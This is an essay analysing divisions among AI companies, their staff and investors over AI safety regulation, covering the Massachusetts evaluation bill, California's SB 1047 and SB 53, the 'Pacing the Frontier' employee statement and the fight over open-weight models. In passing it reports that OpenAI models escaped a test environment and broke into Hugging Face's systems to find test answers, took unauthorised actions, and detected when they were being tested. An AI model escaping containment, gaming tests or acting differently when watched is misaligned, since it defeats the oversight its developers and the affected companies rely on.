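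Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google did too. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August, urging them to copy Illinois instead.

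Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the amendment doesn't make companies wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, although answering evaluators' questions would take up their safety staff's time.

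The timetable is a better reason for concern. Under Rush's text, the duty to hire evaluators could begin on 1 January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year to develop standards for who is qualified. Few organisations can do this work, and some might get much of their income from the companies they judge. The amendment forbids an evaluator to depend financially on a developer, but it lets the developer choose the evaluator and pay it at market rates. The attorney general could arrange pooled funding, which would help, but the amendment guarantees no money.

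Anthropic would also have to pay for evaluations, and would risk an outsider publicly contradicting it several times a year. Its support for this proposal is therefore better evidence of conviction than its support for SB 53. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, because the evaluations might burden OpenAI and Google more if they have been doing less outside testing.

Besides writing a letter, Anthropic paid for a poll, published three days before the Senate debate, in which 75 per cent of Massachusetts voters supported the proposed regulations. GBH (2026), a public broadcaster in Boston, described the proposal at that point as creating a commission to consider matters such as outside auditors, so the poll did not measure support for evaluations every 120 days. Average support for nine specific rules was only 56 per cent. In the autumn Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI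 provisions, discussed them at an Axios event. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. None of this is improper, but it makes Anthropic a participant in the campaign, and legislators should weigh its evidence with that in mind.

Even the Massachusetts proposal does less than some campaigners want. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told GBH that an official should eventually have the power to review experts' findings and block unsafe behaviour. He noted that no state bill provided for this.

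### Waiting for the conference committee

The House had passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). That version contains no rules for frontier AI. On 30 July the two chambers appointed six negotiators, three each, including Finegold, to work out a compromise. Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree. She did not include the safeguards in her original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

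In early December the negotiators had still not finished. The House's chief negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said legislators might not complete all twelve bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Any bills left unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 will lapse.

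The companies' disagreement makes the AI provisions easier to drop. House negotiators who want a quick compromise can cite OpenAI's and Google's objections to the evaluations, and Illinois's law gives them a milder alternative that Anthropic has already supported. But the disagreement may not be what is holding up the bill, which also deals with hundreds of millions of dollars of borrowing and a disputed change to a tax rebate law.

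## AI employees who ask for slower development

Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on the Massachusetts evaluations in August 2026. Three weeks earlier, hundreds of employees at each company had signed the same statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. A campaign that follows only what companies write to legislators will miss this kind of agreement, as well as disagreements between a company and its own staff, which became public well before 2026.

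### Two letters from 2024

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked companies to stop using contracts that forbade criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice the company dropped.

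That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Those at OpenAI, Google and Meta openly contradicted their employers, which all opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it about three weeks later. He feared it would hurt California's AI industry, and a company could have reassured him about that far better than its engineers.

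### What the signatories asked for in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

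They did not say what the tools would be, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, also noted. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts had in mind a neutral way to verify that a slowdown was happening, with the same rules for every company at once. Some suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms.

The signatories also did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". The nuclear freeze was a far more drastic demand. A closer precedent is Isidor Rabi's 1957 visit to Eisenhower, when Rabi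 wanted the government to study a halt to nuclear testing but did not yet recommend one.

According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, this modesty was deliberate. People could sign if they thought the world should prepare for a slowdown, even if they doubted it would ever need one.

### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in a plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones on the first day, 1,134 in all. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The table gives akrolsmir's count by employer, with estimates by Andrew Trask, which thezvi reprints, of the share of each company's staff who signed.

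| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The figures in the last column are rough, because Trask counted signatures slightly later than akrolsmir and took workforce sizes from LinkedIn. His figure for Google, about 10,000, is far below the whole company's staff and presumably covers only Google DeepMind, although some of the Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. Still, Anthropic's staff were clearly the most willing to sign. thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. Meta employees did sign, whereas Time had remarked on their absence from a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

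The signatories cannot be reliably sorted by rank, because many gave no job title and many others gave "member of technical staff", which covers people of very different seniority. The list included a recruiter and an account executive, but also some unusually senior people. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's chief science officer and chief executive, Dario Amodei. SmarterX, an AI education company, lists another chief executive, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, among the later signatories.

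Their comments show how little they had to agree on, and a senator could quote them against one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also highlights Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.

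### When the boss signs too

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

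About three-quarters of the first-day signatories worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were publicly agreeing with their employers, which is hard to call dissent. The Google and Meta employees went further than their companies had, but they did not contradict any stated company position. It is a little odd, then, that almost a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous, including many at Anthropic. They may have worried about hostile strangers or future employers, or valued their privacy.

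A letter from February 2026 is a better example of staff pressing management. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused, and the employees accused it of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They were asking their own bosses to turn down a customer, which could have cost the companies money.

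A restraint campaign might still prefer the July statement, because Amodei can decide what Anthropic does, whereas DeWitt could speak only for himself when he criticised Livermore in 1983. But the executives who signed did not commit their companies to anything. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) argued that people with their standing could have proposed a date, a coalition or a first draft of the criteria. John Schulman of Thinking Machines seems to have noticed this, since he wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

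The campaign group Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, helped organise the statement with another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards. As with SB 53, they got much wider support by asking for much less.

### Objections from both directions

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. The signatories began by writing that a dramatically better future was possible but "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by promising better commutes. He wanted the signatories to write that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control. But thezvi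 thought that far fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop". Both are probably right, so a campaign has to choose between a cautious statement with 1,300 signatures and a blunt one with a few dozen.

Many critics of the statement told the signatories to stop building AI themselves if they were so worried. The signatories answered that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies are level and one stops for six months, it loses customers and researchers to the other, but if both stop, neither falls behind. The AI researcher James Betker, who missed the chance to sign while on vacation, made the same argument in *We Should Slow Down*. He blamed competition and the companies' need to pay off their debts, and concluded that only government could slow them down.

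Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denied that this was a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that recent incidents had made the work so dangerous that it was rational for a company to stop alone, and that each company that stopped would make it easier for the others. He acknowledged that his argument depends on how large the danger is. A company that stopped would also have to assume that its rivals would be ashamed or frightened enough to follow, and nothing in the industry's record makes that a safe assumption.

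Opponents of regulation suspected the opposite motive. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thought it outrageous that the two leading developers wanted the government to promote limits on the whole sector, and predicted that a global body would not restrain China. A joint slowdown could protect the leaders from newcomers, but the signatories had proposed no rule, so nobody could yet say whom one would favour.

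The signatories asked for an international effort because they knew China would have to take part, but they gave no reason why it would. In 1957 Rabi could tell a president who feared losing a race that stopping soon would preserve an American advantage, but *Pacing the Frontier* made no comparable argument.

### What came of it

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He wrote that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", demanded that the three pause development immediately, and promised that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. His demand went well beyond what the scientists had asked for, but he accurately quoted their sentence about a "real risk" of losing control. Campaigners had gained an admission that politicians could repeat, though the signatories found that they could not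 control how it was used.

The companies' behaviour changed less. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly because of concern among staff, while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions. The break-ins alone would have been a good reason to pause. On 28 August, exactly a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

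Jacob Coxon, who had signed in July, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his claim that executives who chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press expressed fear in private. If that is true, Soares was right that the July wording understated what many signatories believed.

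Two of Coxon's colleagues then took a bigger risk than signing a statement their employer liked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

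Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. The resignation may have hurried him, but he had already signed the July statement.

President Trump was unmoved. When reporters asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried instead that the United States might lose its lead over China, which he put at about a year. Three days later he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By then he was responding to calls for a slowdown from the heads of several AI companies as well as their staff.

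### How AI staff differ from weapons physicists

One reader of thezvi's post expected the statement to fail because it reminded him of physicists signing letters against nuclear weapons, who "just didn't end up being a very important voice". Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because officials know they don't understand the subject and want cover for acting. The test ban years suggest that both are partly right. The thousands of signatures Linus Pauling collected did not stop the tests, but Eisenhower stopped them once a few physicists he trusted told him it was safe.

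Those few physicists had security clearances, which AI employees mostly lack. A clearance made it a crime to tell the public much of what mattered, but it let Rabi and Hans Bethe argue with Lewis Strauss about secret evidence in front of the president. AI employees have confidentiality agreements, which companies mainly enforce through civil courts, so they can talk much more freely. Coxon told a reporter that models detecting when people are testing them was "just a daily fact" of his work. A Livermore designer could not have told a reporter about a comparable weakness in a warhead. But AI employees lack the physicists' private access to the president. In the week of the July statement, Altman was the one with meetings planned with the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to mtslive, in *7/28*. A campaign can therefore use employees to persuade voters and legislators, but it has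 to rely on executives or outside scientists to reach a president.

AI employees have somewhat better legal protection than Roy Woodruff had when he complained about Teller's claims for the X-ray laser. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect some of them, but not most of those who signed the July statement, and the rules don't mention essays on social media. Hubinger and Marks depended more on their employer's tolerance than on any law.

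Pay is a bigger difference. Weapons physicists drew salaries from laboratories that had no share price, whereas AI employees often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if a slowdown cut the company's value by a fifth. The risk of such a loss must discourage some employees from speaking, but it makes those who do speak more believable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, and he stressed that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. The July signatories are less convincing by this measure, because a slowdown that bound every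 competitor might not have hurt their shares at all.

Unhappy AI researchers can also change employers easily. A designer who fell out with Livermore could try Los Alamos, which served the same customer, or give up weapons work. Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic before leaving the industry, and Schulman, who helped to found OpenAI, now works for Thinking Machines. Being able to move makes it less frightening to criticise an employer, but it can also leave a company with fewer critics. In 2021, the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, where they had been critics, and started another competitor in the race. Anthropic later became the only large developer to endorse SB 53, so the founders' departure also helped campaigners.

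Far more AI staff than weapons physicists appear to have spoken out, but most did so with their employer's approval. José Fulco counted only a handful of strong dissenters at the weapons laboratories, while Trask's figures imply that 4 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in July. Far fewer have publicly contradicted a current employer over the speed of development. Even Mrinank Sharma, who wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" at Anthropic, did so when he was leaving, Gizmodo reported.

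AI staff have the power to stop work, which the physicists never really used. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He was running OpenAI again within days. The July signatories made no such threat. Coxon came closest when he urged researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. The threat will lose force if AI takes over more of employees' work, because a company that needs fewer engineers has less reason to fear that they will leave. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its own model was writing more than 80 per cent of its code.

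## Investors, chip makers and open-weight developers

Investors as well as staff pressed OpenAI to take Sam Altman back in November 2023. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reports that several of the company's investors were at the centre of the effort. One of them, Vinod Khosla, wrote that his firm wanted Altman back but would "back him in whatever he does next". Altman and some board members had disagreed about how much priority to give business expansion, so these investors were siding with growth.

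Investors and suppliers do not always want what developers want. A developer cares whether a rule will cost it more than it costs its rivals, while a chip maker cares how much computing power everyone buys. A fund with shares in a hundred start-ups may care most about what those start-ups pay to use a model.

### The venture campaign against SB 1047

Two investors led the start-up world's opposition to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Scott Wiener and hired lobbyists, and has since helped fund election groups that oppose strict AI rules. Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". That August, CalMatters, which covers California politics, reported the opponents' claims and the replies to them.

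The letter's most alarming claim was that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which the bill did not provide for. It required developers of very large models to send test results to the state, and made it perjury to lie about how they had designed or tested a model, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. Wiener disputed the claim but removed the perjury clause in August, so the founders may have gained something from an inaccurate complaint.

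Opponents also argued that compliance costs could cripple start-ups. Supporters replied that the bill would not apply to the vast majority of them. Its thresholds of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for adapting one support this claim.

The opponents had a better argument about the models start-ups build on. Many start-ups use models that larger companies give away, and Meta warned that developers would stop releasing them if the law held developers responsible for everything other people did with the models. Meta exaggerated, because the bill covered only catastrophic harm. But the original developer remained responsible for any modified version that cost less than $10 million to make, and removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs far less than that. Meta would have had to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from cheaply modifying its model to help with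 mass murder, and keeping the weights private might have been the only way to do so.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied that the bill only held AI companies to the same standard as makers of other products, and that the companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech". Whether this answers Meta's objection depends on how dangerous the models are. The bill was meant to discourage the release of models that could help someone start a pandemic, but discouraging the release of a model that couldn't would have deprived start-ups of a free tool without making anyone safer.

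Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the best six were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, but China came to dominate open-weight models anyway, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes. The bill might have made this happen sooner.

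Wiener took his case to Y Combinator in person that July. He told the founders that he had no confidence in Congress to act, and that people had also threatened to leave California over its 2018 privacy law but had not left. He also offered to drop the proposed state regulator, which he later did. None of this addressed the supply of free models. An investor whose companies depend on that supply has a reason to oppose a bill even if it exempts all of them.

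### Investors who wanted safeguards

Some venture firms supported safeguards, mostly voluntary ones. In 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, which General Catalyst and other firms had set up, announced AI guidelines that drew on feedback from the US Commerce Department. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the group's pledge with "Absolutely not". According to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*, General Catalyst backed Anthropic and not OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz backed OpenAI and, as of February 2026, had not backed Anthropic.

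Few prominent investors have supported a binding rule. Elon Musk, who endorsed SB 1047, is an exception, but he was running an AI company as well as owning much of it. Greg Jensen, a chief investment officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater, said in September 2026 that people would probably act only once AI had started killing, and that it would be better to deal with the problem beforehand. He was arguing for early action, but that doesn't commit him to any particular law.

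### How investors took the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slower AI development, and Altman and Musk endorsed it. The following Monday, shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13 per cent, and shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 4 per cent, according to *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Share prices move for many reasons, but these falls are consistent with shareholders expecting less spending on AI.

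Amodei had insisted that controlling the pace did not mean cutting investment. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore, warned that if Anthropic and OpenAI did cut research, hiring and capital spending, it would be a substantial shock to financial markets. Gil Luria of DA Davidson doubted the companies would make such cuts. He said he would believe in the slowdown if Anthropic delayed its share listing or went six months without pretraining a model (the first and most expensive stage of training).

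The venture capitalist David Sacks was openly hostile, saying that a company needs nobody's permission not to build superintelligence and that making regulation a condition of stopping was like extortion. Another investor, Bill Gurley, had already criticized Anthropic in *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026), where he says he cannot decide whether to be more afraid of regulatory capture or of people who think they are "midwifing a deity".

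Investors could also have reasons to like a slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that some critics thought Amodei and Altman were courting investors ahead of their share listings. If so, SoftBank's shareholders do not seem to have been persuaded. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that the pledges had also worried some of the start-ups that buy the two companies' models.

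### Owning shares in both rivals

Venture capitalists used to avoid backing direct competitors. A firm would take a large stake in one young company, join its board and advise it. Accel, for example, owned 11.4 per cent of Facebook when Facebook went public (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI tried to preserve something like the old custom of investor loyalty. According to The Information, it asked the investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back Anthropic, xAI and two other rivals, but did not bind them by contract. Altman later denied telling investors that OpenAI would shut them out of future rounds, but admitted warning that those who made "non-passive investments" in competitors would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential information. *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors who had also backed Anthropic by early 2026.

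By September at least 95 investors owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). They made up about two-fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230 backers and a third of Anthropic's 300. The two companies had raised more than $310 billion between them, which was too much for most large funds to ignore. In the first half of the year they received more than 60 per cent of the venture money committed to American start-ups, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Some of the overlap was accidental. Madrona Ventures acquired shares in both because OpenAI bought one of its start-ups and Anthropic bought another.

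An investor who owns shares in two rival companies has less reason to object when one of them is cautious, and little reason to take sides when they disagree over a bill, as happened in Massachusetts. Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of each company and each is worth $1 trillion, so its shares are worth $20 billion in total. If one company slows down alone and $200 billion of its value moves to the other, the fund still has $20 billion. An investor who owned shares only in the slower company would lose a fifth of their value.

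If both companies slowed down and each lost $200 billion in value, the fund would lose $4 billion. But it could gain if the companies saved more on training than they lost in sales, because much of that training only keeps each company level with the other. In a model described by UChicago Harris, the more firms there are in a race for advanced AI, the larger the share of its resources each firm spends on speed and the smaller the share it spends on safety. The model doesn't address who owns the firms, but owners who got two rivals to behave more like one firm should in theory reduce the pressure to favor speed over safety.

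In practice, investors probably have little power over AI developers. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq each hold only small stakes, starting at about 1 per cent, which give them far less influence than Accel had at Facebook. OpenAI's warning also gave investors a reason to stay passive. Many large funds also own shares in chip and cloud companies, which receive much of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on the race, so a slowdown would cut those companies' revenue. Shared ownership therefore makes investors less inclined to favour one developer over another, but gives them little reason to campaign for restraint.

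### Nvidia and the open-weight statement

Chip makers have the simplest interest. Nvidia gains whenever a new model creates demand for its processors, no matter who trains the model or whether anyone pays to use it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at the same San Francisco conference as Amodei on 15 September 2026, and that his advice was to "run as fast as you can".

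Free models suit Nvidia particularly well, because people who save money on the model can spend more on running it. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes its release as a shock that set off an industry campaign, because some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of such models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a joint statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, the French open-weight developer Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

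Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, General Catalyst, SpaceX and the chip makers AMD and Intel. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

The signatories made several arguments:

- Competition: businesses and universities can build on a free model without paying "frontier-model prices for every task", and a few providers cannot keep the profits of AI to themselves.
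- Control: customers can keep their own data and need not depend on one supplier.
- Security: outsiders can inspect an open model, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.
- China: "premature restrictions" would weaken American leadership and drive innovation overseas.

They admitted that a developer loses control of the weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they did not accept that this justified a ban. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower measures.

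Nvidia followed up on 27 July by launching an alliance to promote open models as tools for defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) gives the alliance's best example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of that month's attack by models from OpenAI, a closed-model company, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it had to use open ones. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models, though developers could also solve the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted closed models.

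In a reply that Anthropic published the same day, Amodei wrote that his company had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of what the signatories said about competition and customers' control. He disagreed about security, arguing that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas vaccines and other defences would take years, so giving everyone the same model could favour the attacker. He thought testing should settle the question, and wanted the law to require testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed.

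Amodei also saw the Chinese threat differently. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not hinder the Chinese military, but that denying China advanced chips and acting against large-scale distillation would. Chip restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales, while action against distillation would mainly protect companies like Anthropic. Both sides cited national security in support of policies that suited their businesses. That doesn't make either side wrong, but it is a reason to check their claims separately.

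Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain by commercial interest, since free models could force them to cut prices. However, the statement required nothing of them, and Google also earns money by renting out computing power. Four days after the statement appeared, OpenAI supported the employees' call for tools to slow development. A company can consistently favour open models in general and want a way to slow the most advanced research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed slowing down more firmly. Semafor reports that he argued against letting superintelligence be "restricted to a few institutions".

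Three of Anthropic's backers, Amazon, Google and General Catalyst, signed the open-weights letter that Anthropic did not sign. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon and Google have cloud businesses that can run any developer's models, and General Catalyst invests in many companies that use them.

### Nostalgia for the rules they had fought

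In 2026 the Trump administration gave some executives a new reason to want regulation. It used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks in June, after a dispute over a security flaw, and it managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that executives at frontier companies thought this improvised approach more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) also reported that people in the industry wanted Biden-style rules, which wealthy Silicon Valley donors had helped Trump win in 2024 partly to get rid of. Techdirt had made the same comparison in May in its headline, *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026).

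By October the mood in San Francisco was very different. The administration had settled for a 308-word voluntary safety agreement, and venture capitalists and founders at Tech Week events, some of which Andreessen Horowitz had organised, were delighted. At one event, an analyst from the data firm PitchBook pointed to $13.5 billion of federal defence spending on AI and autonomous systems.

The executives who were nostalgic for Biden's rules were largely different people from the crowd at Tech Week. The executives ran companies whose products the government had just delayed, while the Tech Week crowd mostly funded or ran smaller firms that it had left alone. Campaigners could offer the first group a law with known thresholds and deadlines in place of surprise orders. But these executives wanted to be able to plan their launches, and did not necessarily want fewer of them.

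### No investors to persuade at Los Alamos

Private investors and companies played little separate part in the campaigns over nuclear weapons. The government funded the laboratories, which had no shares, and argued on behalf of the missile makers.

Because the government was the weapons laboratories' only paymaster, it could also afford to secure their consent. The stewardship programme that helped Clinton win over the laboratory directors cost about $4.5 billion a year. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 1 per cent fall in its value would cost them more than twice the programme's annual budget. No government could compensate AI investors for a serious slowdown the way presidents compensated the weapons laboratories.

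### Do investors' positions follow their holdings?

Companies and investors mostly take positions that match their commercial interests. Nvidia wants more models, cloud companies want more customers for computing power, and start-up investors want cheap models for their start-ups. Anthropic, which sells a closed model and has no large cloud or chip business, was the company that refused to sign. Musk's support for SB 1047 and Jensen's remark fit this pattern less well, but other investors didn't follow either man.

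A campaign can still use a split that comes from what investors and companies own, because such splits are easier to predict than changes of mind. The investors who fought SB 1047 and the companies behind the July statement were defending access to free models. They have much less reason to fight a law that requires testing for only the few most capable models, as Amodei's proposal roughly would. But Kimi K3, a free model, came close to the frontier. If a law covers the best free models, the investors will have the same reason to oppose it that they had to oppose SB 1047 in 2024.

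## Whether the divisions between AI companies will last

Investors' holdings change slowly, but an AI company can change its policy in weeks. In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to punish developers for choosing the wrong precautions before their models had done any harm. By November 2026 it wanted the federal government to be able to stop a dangerous model that was still in training. OpenAI warned in 2024 that state laws would slow American companies in their race with China, but by November 2026 it was proposing limits on how capable AI should become. Campaigners had used the two companies' disagreements in California and Massachusetts. If those disagreements end, a campaign's prospects will depend on what the companies agree on.

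### Six companies over three years

The 2024 entries in the table are mostly positions on SB 1047, which required safety tests and prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Many of the 2026 entries come from *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policy statements of all these companies except xAI. A dash means the company's position that year is unclear. The table omits the rows for Google's and Microsoft's positions on slowing development, and for Meta's and xAI's on preemption, because they are unclear throughout.

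| Company | Question | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing | Companies choose their own tests (July) | Companies publish their own tests (September) | Mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders (November) | Much stricter |
| Anthropic | Power to block | Only in an imminent catastrophe (July) | Backed SB 53, which has no such power (September) | Yes, including during training (November) | Much stricter |
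| Anthropic | Slowing down | — | — | Yes, without a pause (September) | New |
| Anthropic | Preemption | Only for a very strong federal law | Against preemption with no federal law (June) | Draft bill overriding state frontier laws (October); states free to go further in most areas (November) | Weaker, then firmer |
| OpenAI | Testing | Backed a federal testing institute, opposed SB 1047 (August) | — | Audits in every state law (by November), but not the Massachusetts evaluations (August) | Stricter |
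| OpenAI | Power to block | Opposed SB 1047 (August) | — | Proof of safeguards at each threshold, no enforcer named (November) | Partly stricter |
| OpenAI | Slowing down | Warned that state laws would slow US companies (August) | — | Shared limits on capability (November) | Reversed |
| OpenAI | Preemption | Federal rules, not state ones (August) | California should accept federal or European compliance (August) | State laws as a bridge to a national standard (by November) | Softer |
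| Google | Testing | Opposed SB 1047 (by August) | Took no side on SB 53 (September) | Yearly audits of a company's own procedures (by November) | Stricter |
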